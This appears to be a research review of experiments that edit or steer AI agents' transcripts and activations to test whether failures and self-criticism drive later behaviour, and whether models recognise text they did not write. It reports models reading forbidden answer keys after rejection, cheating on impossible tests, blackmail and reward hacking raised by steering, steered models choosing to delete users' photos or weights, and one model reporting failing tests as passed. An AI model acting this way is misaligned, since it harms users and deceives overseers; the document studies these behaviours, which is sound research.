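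Telling the open-weight models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of answers to a puzzle in which the solver has to make 24 from four numbers. The models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written without it. A failed attempt can therefore influence the approach of later answers as well as their wording, and a description that removes the exact call but keeps the plan may leave some of that influence in place.

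Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, varied the number of past errors while keeping the length of the history the same. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

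Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse as that share rose. Since every history had the same number of turns, length can't explain the difference. A researcher studying an agent could use the same design and replace failed attempts with successful ones, which avoids the gaps that deletion leaves.

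Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may seem to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose models also reasoned. One difference is that a wrong solution contains a method the model can copy, while a wrong total does not. Most current agents reason before they act, so simple errors in their history may matter less than complicated plans that failed.

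Changing only the final answer can also create a contradiction, because it leaves any correct working the model wrote above a wrong result. Sinha and colleagues point out that such a history tests how the model handles inconsistency. Accuracy still fell when they generated faulty working to match the wrong answers.

They also judged that a similar pattern occurred in about 20% of real failed runs on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and 48% on ALFWorld. But those runs were unedited, so a difficult task could have caused both the early errors and the later ones.

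### Replacing the model's turns with a placeholder

Neutralization replaces the text of a model's turn with a phrase that carries no information, so model and user turns still alternate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested it on conversations in which a user reveals a task gradually over several messages. They replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The same edit could remove an agent's distressed replies.

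Neutralization raised the average score by .027 on a scale from 0 to 1, from .550 to .577, across 2,973 conversations with five models. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that required tool calls but fell by .133 on programming tasks, possibly because the earlier replies contained code the model could have built on. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by .149, while the other four models improved.

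Neutralization also makes a transcript much shorter, which could improve performance by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by .069 and the length-matched version by .068, so shortening the history doesn't explain the improvement. The control doesn't show whether the model reacted to the strange text, since few models would answer a request by repeating one word 80 times.

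Even a single "Acknowledged" is off-policy in most conversations, and the user's later messages still respond to the removed replies. The experiment measures the effect of removing the replies' content while keeping the user's messages fixed. Li and colleagues note that a real user might have written different messages.

### Editing one turn at a time

Li and colleagues then looked for the individual replies that affected the final score. In a method they call Turn Surgery, they replaced one reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it and had the model regenerate all its later replies. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations that had gone badly, making about six edits per conversation. At least one edit improved the final score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%).

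This figure is the share of conversations in which the best of several attempts helped, not the success rate for editing a turn. The average edit was much less successful. When each conversation is given equal weight, 31.5% of edits improved the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% made it worse.

As with the debugging tools that try several corrections, luck alone can produce a high figure. If each edit had a 15% chance of improving the score at random, at least one of six would do so in 62% of conversations. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but the results still varied. They picked 60 edits with large effects and reran each one twice, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

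The choice of conversations also affects the results. Li and colleagues included only those in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, these conversations all started at 0, so an edit could not lower the score. This selection problem also affects the average improvement of .148 from Turn Surgery.

In the earlier neutralization experiment, looking only at the conversations that had failed would have overestimated the benefit ninefold. On pass-or-fail tasks, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain over all 1,924 conversations was 108 successes, or 5.6 percentage points.

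The useful edits were also concentrated in certain conversations. If the 31.5% of edits that helped had been spread at random, about 90% of conversations would have contained at least one. Only 63.7% did, which suggests that some failures were easy to reverse and others were not. Some of the easy ones might have disappeared in a rerun without edits, and a placebo like the one Canale and Soulis used would show whether they did. Turn Surgery is therefore better at finding turns worth examining than at showing what caused a failure.

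### Changing only what the model reads

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by changing only text that the model read and having the model write everything after the change. No later turn is then left over from the original situation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

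CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour in them. An investigator agent then proposes causes and tests them. For each test, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit. Another model then checks how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The code did the same thing in both versions, so the misleading names were very probably the cause.

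In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The channel is famous, so Gemma might have produced the name unaided, but it also appeared in the prompt as a default setting for a different tool. When the investigator changed that default to a made-up name, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc".

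Both edits were things the model could easily have encountered in ordinary use, since programmers do name parameters "a" and "b" and tools have various default settings. Gemma writes all of its own text, so the researcher doesn't need to know what it would plausibly have written.

Prompt edits can still mislead if they change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model flag such edits. They also had an agent recreate each edit from a short description, to check that the result didn't depend on the exact wording. About 90% of the cases passed each check. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. With 30 responses on each side, the margin of error on the difference can reach 25 points, so the 50-point threshold is demanding, but an edit counted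 as ineffective may still have a moderate effect.

They treat the measured changes as facts but the written explanations only as suggestions, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Reading the transcript could not replace running the experiment: given only the transcript and a proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly predicted whether the edit would matter in about three quarters of cases, compared with half by guessing. Tools that read the model's internal activity didn't improve its predictions.

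CHIVE has not been tried on long agent runs. Its transcripts end with a user's message, and the model's response is at most 500 tokens long. Some transcripts contain earlier assistant turns, which may no longer fit if an edit comes before them. In a blog post about the project, Karvonen and colleagues add that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates one suspected cause.

The easiest edit of this kind for the coding agent is to the sixth test result. The researcher could change it from twelve failing tests to one, then let the agent continue. The earlier turns still fit the edited result, and the agent writes all the later ones. This tests how the agent responds to the latest error, but the first five failures remain in the transcript.

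To test the effect of all six, the researcher has to restart from the first attempt and give the agent milder results throughout. The agent may then take a different route, fix the bug on its third attempt and never face a sixth failure. Those runs belong in the comparison, because avoiding further failures is one way milder errors could save the project. The files also have to match the messages. If a result shows that eleven tests now pass while the code on disk still fails all twelve, the agent may discover the contradiction as soon as it runs a single test.

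## Prefilling the agent's comments about itself

Changing the test results shows how the coding agent responds to errors, but not whether writing "I am a failure" made it more likely to delete the project. In the blackmail scenario, declarations of self-preservation had almost no visible effect on the agent's decision, so a comment that seems to explain an action may not have caused it.

The obvious experiment is to prefill self-criticism in the agent's comments and count the deletions it then makes. Most of the research so far instead measures whether distressed text leads to more distressed text, but an agent could write more distressed text without becoming more destructive.

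### Rejecting every answer

Soligo and colleagues studied distress in conversations without tools. The model gets a task, and a user rejects its every answer. In one impossible puzzle, the model must reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way. The user writes "No, that's not right" or something similar up to seven times. Other conversations begin with easy questions or with requests from real users.

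Claude Sonnet 4 then picks out the most negative quote in each response and scores it from 0 to 10. Mild confusion scores 1 or 2, strong distress 5 or 6, and complete breakdown 9 or 10. Trying many approaches doesn't count as distress without explicitly emotional language. A second model rescored 260 responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's.

Scores of 5 or more count as high frustration. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn runs reached high frustration. Outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of runs did.

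In one control, the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" in place of the rejections, and Gemma's average on the puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7. Soligo and colleagues conclude that negative feedback drives the distress, and that being stuck for several turns isn't enough to cause it. However, a model that reads "Okay" may have no sign that it is stuck.

Another control kept the rejections but replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies with "[Previous response omitted]", similar to neutralizing ordinary turns. By turn 5, about 14% of responses showed high frustration, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were left in.

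Gemma's earlier replies therefore greatly amplify its distress, but it is unclear which part of them does so. They contain failed calculations, apologies, promises to be more careful and self-criticism. Removing the replies also removes the record of how many approaches have failed. A narrower edit would keep every calculation and remove only Gemma's remarks about itself.

Copying is a rival explanation. Gumaan found that small agents repeat a failed call mostly because its wording is in the transcript. Similarly, an apology in the transcript could make another more likely, regardless of what the model computes about its progress.

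Soligo and colleagues also put the whole conversation into a single user message, with Gemma's replies quoted after the words "Previously you responded". By turn 8, 77% of responses showed high frustration, about as many as in the ordinary format. The distressed text can therefore have this effect even in a user message, although the message still attributes it to the model. Researchers could use the same format with hosted models that reject prefills, at least for questions about tone.

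### Prefills cut at the first emotional word

To find out whether Gemma's distress came from post-training, Soligo and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base versions, which haven't had that training. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, so the team wrote the beginning of a reply and had each model finish it.

They took 20 of Gemma's high-frustration responses, half to numerical puzzles and half to text questions. They made two prefills from each puzzle response. One kept only the first 20 tokens of the turn, before any emotion appeared, and the other ended at the first emotional word, which Claude had located. They made only the second kind from each text response. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every prefill, and the judge scored only the new text.

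After the early cut, post-trained Gemma reached high frustration in 6% of continuations and base Gemma in 2%. Post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. When the prefill ended at the first emotional word of an answer to a text question, the base models reached high frustration in 5 to 14% of continuations. In general, post-training made Gemma more frustrated and the other two less, so the same prefill can lead to different amounts of distress in different models.

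Claude paraphrased every prefill before any model saw it, keeping the meaning and the strength of the emotion. Otherwise Gemma would have continued its own text while the other models continued Gemma's, and a difference in style could have been mistaken for a difference in temperament. But paraphrasing also makes the text off-policy for every model, including Gemma. For example, one of Gemma's replies ends mid-apology with "for prematurely giving", where the next word was presumably "up". The paraphrase has "for too early conceding", which few models would write.

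Paraphrasing doesn't remove all of Gemma's advantage, because it covers only the last turn and leaves any earlier replies in Gemma's original words. The paraphrases may also be closer to one model's style than another's. Researchers could check this by measuring each model's surprisal per token on the prefills.

This design suits comparisons between models better than estimates of how often Gemma spirals into distress. The 6% after the early cut looks low, given that all the original responses had scored at least 5. Some of the drop is expected because the team chose those responses for their high scores. Gemma may also have returned to a calmer tone because the paraphrase didn't sound like its own writing. Also running Gemma from its original wording would show how much the paraphrasing affects the result.

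### Distress that a calm model continues

Soligo and colleagues then retrained Gemma with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair of training examples more likely. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to puzzles reduced the share of high-frustration responses in their tests from 35% to 0.3%.

The retrained model rarely started a spiral but often continued one. The team took extremely distressed responses, scoring 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest, and had the retrained model continue from there. Of its continuations, 38% still scored 5 or more, a lower rate than the original Gemma's and about the same as the base model's. None of the models recovered consistently.

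These prefills were very unlike anything the retrained model would write, yet it kept up the distress in more than a third of cases. In the blackmail study, models often ignored or overrode a single hand-written sentence. The distress prefills were longer, containing most of a distressed response. The outcomes also differ, because a text predictor continues a text in the same tone by default, whereas blackmail requires a decision.

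The 38% therefore shows that a model can keep producing distressed text that it would hardly ever begin on its own. The tests gave the model nothing to delete, so the result doesn't show that it would do anything drastic. Soligo and colleagues say their tests mostly elicit self-deprecation and seldom change the model's behaviour. In one exception, Gemini Flash told the user that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

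They also looked for emotion inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. They converted the activations into scores for about 1,200 emotion words and compared these with the scores on ordinary conversations. Partway through one long, frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal. When the retrained model processed the same text, its scores for anger and sadness never rose above 0.2.

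The original model's scores for negative emotions were already high just before the first emotional word. If the scores measure what they appear to, the model was describing a state it was already in when it criticized itself, and deleting that sentence wouldn't remove what produced it. The evidence is tentative, because the only way to check such scores is against the sentiment of the text.

### Rejection and forbidden answer keys

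Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejection also changes what a model does in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They define functional welfare as welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is meeting its goals, whether or not the model feels anything. They too used Gemma 3 27B, and first confirmed that rejection raises its frustration. Four rejections of an ordinary request raised the judged frustration score by 4.25 points out of 10, compared with a matched conversation without rejections.

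They then wrote 72 new scenarios. In each, Gemma received up to seven rejections, or as many neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, using a tool to open a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim, or quitting. Gemma misbehaved in 65% of runs after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from reading the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points.

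The researchers wrote only the user's side of these conversations, so all of Gemma's turns were on-policy. The results are good evidence that rejection causes rule-breaking in this model, but they don't show whether Gemma's comments about itself contribute. In one reply, Gemma admitted defeat but expressed little despair, writing "I have exhausted all logical approaches" and announcing that it would open the file.

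To see which signals came before misbehaviour, Jhaveri and colleagues trained two probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, one for frustration and one for desperation. They trained the probes on separate stories about setbacks, with no examples of misbehaviour. They then read both probes on the last reply before each opportunity and adjusted for the number of rejections. A one-standard-deviation increase in either probe raised the log-odds of misbehaviour, log[p / (1 − p)], by 0.27. This multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%.

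The judge's frustration score for the same reply didn't predict misbehaviour. If distressed wording pushed Gemma towards breaking rules, rule-breaking should have been most common after the most distressed replies. This result is evidence against a large effect of the wording, but it isn't decisive, because the score is a single number for the whole reply and measures frustration in general rather than self-criticism.

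The probes' success doesn't prove that desperation causes misbehaviour either. The probes may partly detect how hopeless the task looks, and the researchers chose some details of the calculation during the analysis. Pushing Gemma's activations towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 points, about as much as pushing them in a random direction did. Jhaveri and colleagues consider this only weak evidence against a causal role because the push was small.

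### The same history for different models

Jhaveri and colleagues also retrained Gemma in several ways to make it less frustrated. In one version, they trained it on its own correct solutions to arithmetic problems, narrated in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. A calmer model writes calmer replies, which stay in its context on every later turn. Those replies could fully explain any drop in misbehavior.

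To rule this out, they gave each retrained model the original Gemma's seven-rejection conversations, token for token, and compared what the models did next. The original misbehaved in 64.7% of runs and the neutrally narrated version in 48.4%. All five retrained versions they compared misbehaved less often than the original. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must come from the training.

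Most of this difference had little to do with distress, because the retrained models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations. Only two reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection, by 12.5 and 18.7 points. One was trained to have a joyful persona, and the other on documents that present failure as a normal part of long projects. Both became worse at correcting errors.

However, the original Gemma wrote the replies in these conversations, and a retrained model would seldom have written such distressed ones. If they influenced the retrained model less for that reason, it would look more resilient in this test than in its own conversations.

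It would help to run the reverse comparison, with the original Gemma continuing conversations in which a retrained model had responded calmly to the same rejections. If Gemma then misbehaved less than it does after its own replies, the difference in the replies' text would have affected its behavior. If it misbehaved just as much, it might only have been unaffected by a calm history that it wouldn't have written.

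### Changing activations instead of words

Steering changes a model's internal state without typing anything into its transcript. While the model runs, the researcher adds a fixed vector v to its activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of text, such as passages expressing desperation and neutral ones. The number α sets the strength and direction of the push.

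Jhaveri and colleagues report a result from Sofroniew and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% and its rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%. The scenario stayed the same, so a change in internal state was enough to produce drastic action. Typing "I am desperate" might not have the same effect, because the words might change the model's internal state much less, or the model might dismiss them.

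An agent may also be in the state that leads to deletions without ever calling itself a failure. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research for the finding that cheating driven by desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text.

Their own experiments used a direction for a task going badly, built from short stories about everyday work, such as tuning a piano. They told the models writing the stories to avoid emotional words. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, on which it cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction cut this to 39%, and subtracting a desperation vector cut it to 64%. The agent still recognized that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

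These pushes were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural state probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Doubling the steering strength stopped the cheating altogether, but the agent also stopped registering its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The results also differed in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

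Steering can also produce self-criticism and deletions. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered 25 open-weight models with a pain vector while the models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. At moderate strengths, the models wrote that they were worthless or "a failure". In separate tests, three Qwen models fine-tuned for the task had to choose between buttons. With steering, they chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without it. Random vectors and a fear vector of the same size had much weaker effects.

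If one internal change can cause an agent both to criticize itself and to delete something, the self-criticism could accompany the deletion without contributing to it. But the two effects appeared in different tests, and only under artificial steering. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that conversations that raised the pain signal without steering didn't lead the model to choose the harmful option.

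A steered model also writes different words and later reads them, so steering may still have an effect through the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated this effect from any other effect of steering in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had a model write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and steered it towards a positive or negative state while it wrote about one of them. They then switched the steering off and had it choose between the two. They repeated the choice after the model had reprocessed the same passages without steering, which left only the influence of the words.

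The words alone shifted the choice. The stored computation from the steered run had an additional effect, even though the visible text was identical. This second effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-32B.

An ordinary run has no such leftover from steering, so the model computes the agent's "mood" after the sixth error from the transcript, including the errors and the agent's own comments. The comment can influence the deletion by changing that state. A researcher can change the comment, keep the errors the same, and measure how much the deletion rate changes.

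A change in an internal reading can't replace that measurement. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave a small Qwen agent a command-line tool that always failed, then inserted a user message after at least five failed attempts. With a reassuring first-person message, the agent gave up in 36% of runs, up from 8%. The same words in random order had no effect. An impersonal version moved most of the emotion probes about as far as the first-person one, but the agent gave up in only 14% of those runs.

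### What each design can support

None of these experiments changes only the agent's self-criticism and then counts drastic actions. They support narrower claims:

| Design | What changes | What it can show about the agent's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections or neutral replies | The user's messages | Whether rejection produces distressed comments and misbehaviour, but not whether one leads to the other |
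| Placeholders for earlier replies | All of the model's earlier text | Whether earlier replies feed later distress, but not which part of them does |
| Distressed prefill | The start of a reply | Whether distressed text continues, or leads to an action if the test includes one |
| Probes compared with judged text | Nothing | Which of them better predicts misbehaviour |
| Identical histories | The model | Whether training changes the response to the same comments |
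| Steering | The activations | Whether an internal state can produce comments and actions, but not whether the comments matter |

### An on-policy version of the test

Gemma 3 27B is a good model for testing self-criticism directly. Its weights are open, it criticizes itself without being told to, and it reads forbidden answer keys more often after rejection. Impossible puzzles also help, because the user can truthfully send the same rejection whether Gemma's reply is calm or self-critical.

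The researcher runs a conversation up to the sixth rejection, samples Gemma's next reply 1,000 times, and sorts the replies by whether they contain self-criticism. The user then sends the seventh rejection, and the answer key becomes available. The researcher counts how often Gemma opens the key in each group.

All 1,000 replies follow the same text, so earlier despair can't explain a difference between the self-critical replies and the others. But a self-critical reply might contain fewer attempts or be more likely to mention the answer key, so the researcher should compare replies that match on content like this. With 200 self-critical replies, 800 others, and answer-key rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in rates would be about 8 percentage points.

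A single reply may have little effect if distress builds up over the conversation. In a longer version, the researcher draws up to 20 replies on every turn and keeps the first calm one, or the first self-critical one in the other group. If a fifth of Gemma's replies are calm at each point, about 92% of conversations could stay calm for seven turns, compared with 45% if the researcher draws up to ten replies per turn. When no calm reply appears, the researcher should keep an ordinary one and continue, because discarding the conversation would bias the comparison.

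Soligo and colleagues collected calm training examples by adding reassurance to the prompts and then removing it from the finished conversations. In this experiment, replies obtained that way would be off-policy, because Gemma would have written them in response to reassurance that is no longer in the transcript.

The researcher can also test the prefill by adding "I am a failure" to one group of calm replies and a neutral sentence of similar length to another. If Gemma's own self-criticism makes it open the answer key more often, but the added self-criticism has no more effect than the neutral sentence, a prefill experiment alone would have missed that influence.

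The on-policy comparison won't work with models that almost never express distress, because the self-critical group would be nearly empty.

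## How a model could recognise text it did not write

If a researcher adds "I am a failure" to one of Gemma's calm replies and nothing changes, Gemma may have treated the sentence as someone else's. It can't remember whether it wrote the sentence, since the transcript is all that carries over between steps. It can only judge from the text and from what it computes while processing the text. Four cues could help:

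- The wording may be improbable at that point in the transcript.
- The style may be unlike the model's own.
- The content may contradict the model's habits or the rest of the transcript.
- The text may not match what the model's activations were preparing just before it.

Any careful reader or other model could use the third cue. The first and last cues depend on the model's own predictions, so an outsider would have to run the model to use them.

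### Improbable wording

A model predicts each token before it processes it, even in text that someone else wrote, so it can register how far a typed word departs from its prediction. G. and Lindsey found that models represent this surprise internally and that it affects what they write next. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a context, added a single token from somewhere in its range of predictions, and measured how its entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

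(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the added token, S is that token's surprise, and H′ is the entropy of the next prediction. The constants a and β come from fitting the line. When a model samples its own text, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero. In a chat, β was strongly negative, which means the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Without chat formatting, β was close to zero.

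Suppose the entropy H of a model's prediction for the next word is 0.5 nats, and a researcher types a word to which the model gave a probability of 1%. The word's surprise S is 4.6 nats, so (S − H) / H is about 8, and the model should become less certain about what comes next. Pushing the activations towards high surprise also raised entropy, which suggests that the model's internal signal of surprise is part of what makes it less certain.

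One surprising word is weak evidence of an edit, because models sometimes sample unlikely words themselves. A paragraph that is improbable throughout is much stronger evidence.

### An unfamiliar style

Models have lower entropy on their own text, and G. and Lindsey found that this held even when all five models they compared were playing a pirate or a scientist. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

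A model may process its own text differently without being able to say which text is its own. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* that this small chat model could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while its base version could not. They also found a vector that made the model claim or deny having written almost any text.

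Other results are less encouraging. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts by all ten, and its subtitle refers to the "incapability" of AI self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a study in which models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it.

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, reports the test closest to transcript editing. One model writes a story, a second model (sometimes the same one) changes part of it, and the first must identify which part changed. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a lot between pairs of models. Within a pair, edits could be easy or difficult to detect depending on which model made them. Accuracy fell in longer stories and was worst for edits near the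 beginning or end.

A model can therefore find traces of an edit in text it wrote. But these models were told that the story contained an edit and only had to locate it. An agent in a transcript experiment is not told about any edit, and its transcript is usually much longer than a story.

### A mismatch with earlier activations

Lindsey tested whether Claude models compare a word in their own turn with what they had been about to say. The experiment works like this:

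1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer.
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically says it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds a "bread" vector to the model's activations while it processes the sentence, before the prefilled word.
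5. The user asks the same question again.

Lindsey made the vector by subtracting the model's average activations for 100 other words from its activations when it was asked to talk about bread. With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word. In one example, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the explanation.

Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model disowned the word in each reply. As a control, Lindsey added a vector for a different word, to check whether any disturbance would make the model apologize less. Adding the matching vector after the prefilled word, during the user's question, had no similar effect. Of the nine Claude models compared, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many others showed a smaller one.

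The model's verdict therefore depends partly on its internal state before the word, but that state needn't be a memory of an intention. The "bread" vector could have changed what the sentence suggested to the model, making bread seem a reasonable answer when it looked back. Lindsey checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence, but it could do so even if the sentence now suggested bread. Lindsey describes a spectrum from working out the likely answer again from the text to consulting a stored intention.

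G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They reused the request to think of a food with the "Haggis is" prefill, and asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. They then replaced the stored computation for the user's message with that from a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, the probability that the model would report a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the other. In all eight topics tested, the opposite swap could make the model report that an answer it had written itself was prefilled.

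The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. However, a request to describe haggis contains the word "haggis", so the swap may have changed the request the model was checking its answer against, as well as any plan it had stored.

The part of the swap that affected the model's internal signals for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict. A model might therefore become less certain after an improbable sentence and still say, when asked, that it wrote the sentence. This may help explain why resistance often occurs without detection.

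### How specific the model's reports are

Several replies have questioned what such reports show. Most concern another of Lindsey's experiments, in which the user asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought" and what the thought is about. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

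They also prefilled the model's turn with a concept word such as "Bread" in place of its "Ok". Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought, so an out-of-place word was not enough to make them report this kind of tampering. But nobody asked the models whether they had written the word, so they may have noticed it was odd and still answered correctly.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added prompts that pushed a model towards a concept without editing its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these prompts as injections into their activations, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. If reports about transcripts work the same way, an agent that says its history looks wrong may be reacting to a strange but genuine tool result.

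The prompt can also produce false positives. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B detected injected concepts with 75.2% accuracy in one version of the test. Adding a document in favour of introspection to the prompt lowered accuracy to 37.9%, largely because false positives rose to 97%. Asking an agent whether a sentence was "an accident" could also encourage it to disown the sentence. Lindsey's main comparison avoids this problem because the question is the same with and without the vector.

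Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected vectors. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, with no false alarms. However, a trained model missed almost all vectors that pointed in very different directions from those used in training.

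Detection also did not help the models resist steering. When Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers, all five gave those answers more often after the fine-tuning than before it. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The fine-tuning itself may have made the models less robust, but an agent that can report an intervention may still be influenced by it.

### The same text in another role

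The chat format labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and this label can make a model less likely to question the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. In one example the mistake was "The answer is 3", in response to 1 + 1. The measure is

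blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 40% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often capable of correcting the error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits the earlier arithmetic experiment, where a reasoning model usually caught an altered digit if it could finish its working.

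Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separates the user's role from the model's. Pushing the activations towards the user's role made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns. But the comparison changes more than the label, because an error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's turn leaves the model partway through one. Tsui therefore doesn't extend the claim from conversational role to authorship.

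Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. They separately varied whether the action appeared in a user's message or in the model's own turn, and whether the same model or another source had produced it. Models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this placement made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code that it had written after following a planted instruction.

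The bias was strongest when a model rated actions it had produced, and it often disappeared when the model rated another model's actions. Khullar and colleagues measured how well ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own code, it scored 0.99 if the code appeared in a user's message and 0.92 if it appeared in one of GPT-5's earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on the same code in both formats.

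Telling a model in words that it had written the code made little difference. The role label and the text itself both seem to matter, so a model can treat its own work differently from a prefill even when no one asks who wrote it. If a researcher replaces the coding agent's command with one from another model, the agent may judge the replacement more critically than its own command. However, Khullar and colleagues ran only short tests and didn't study long agent runs.

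### Which edits the cues would expose

The cues suggest where each kind of edit is most vulnerable:

| Edit | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| A typed sentence | Improbable wording, an unfamiliar style, or a mismatch with what the model was about to say |
| A turn from another model | Style, especially in a long passage |
| A turn from another run of the same model | Details that don't fit this transcript |
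| "Acknowledged" in place of a turn | Improbable wording, and later messages that respond to the missing text |
| A deleted error message | Later turns that refer to it |
| A change to the latest tool result | A conflict with the files or with earlier results |
| A resampled turn | Nothing that would not also appear in an unedited run |

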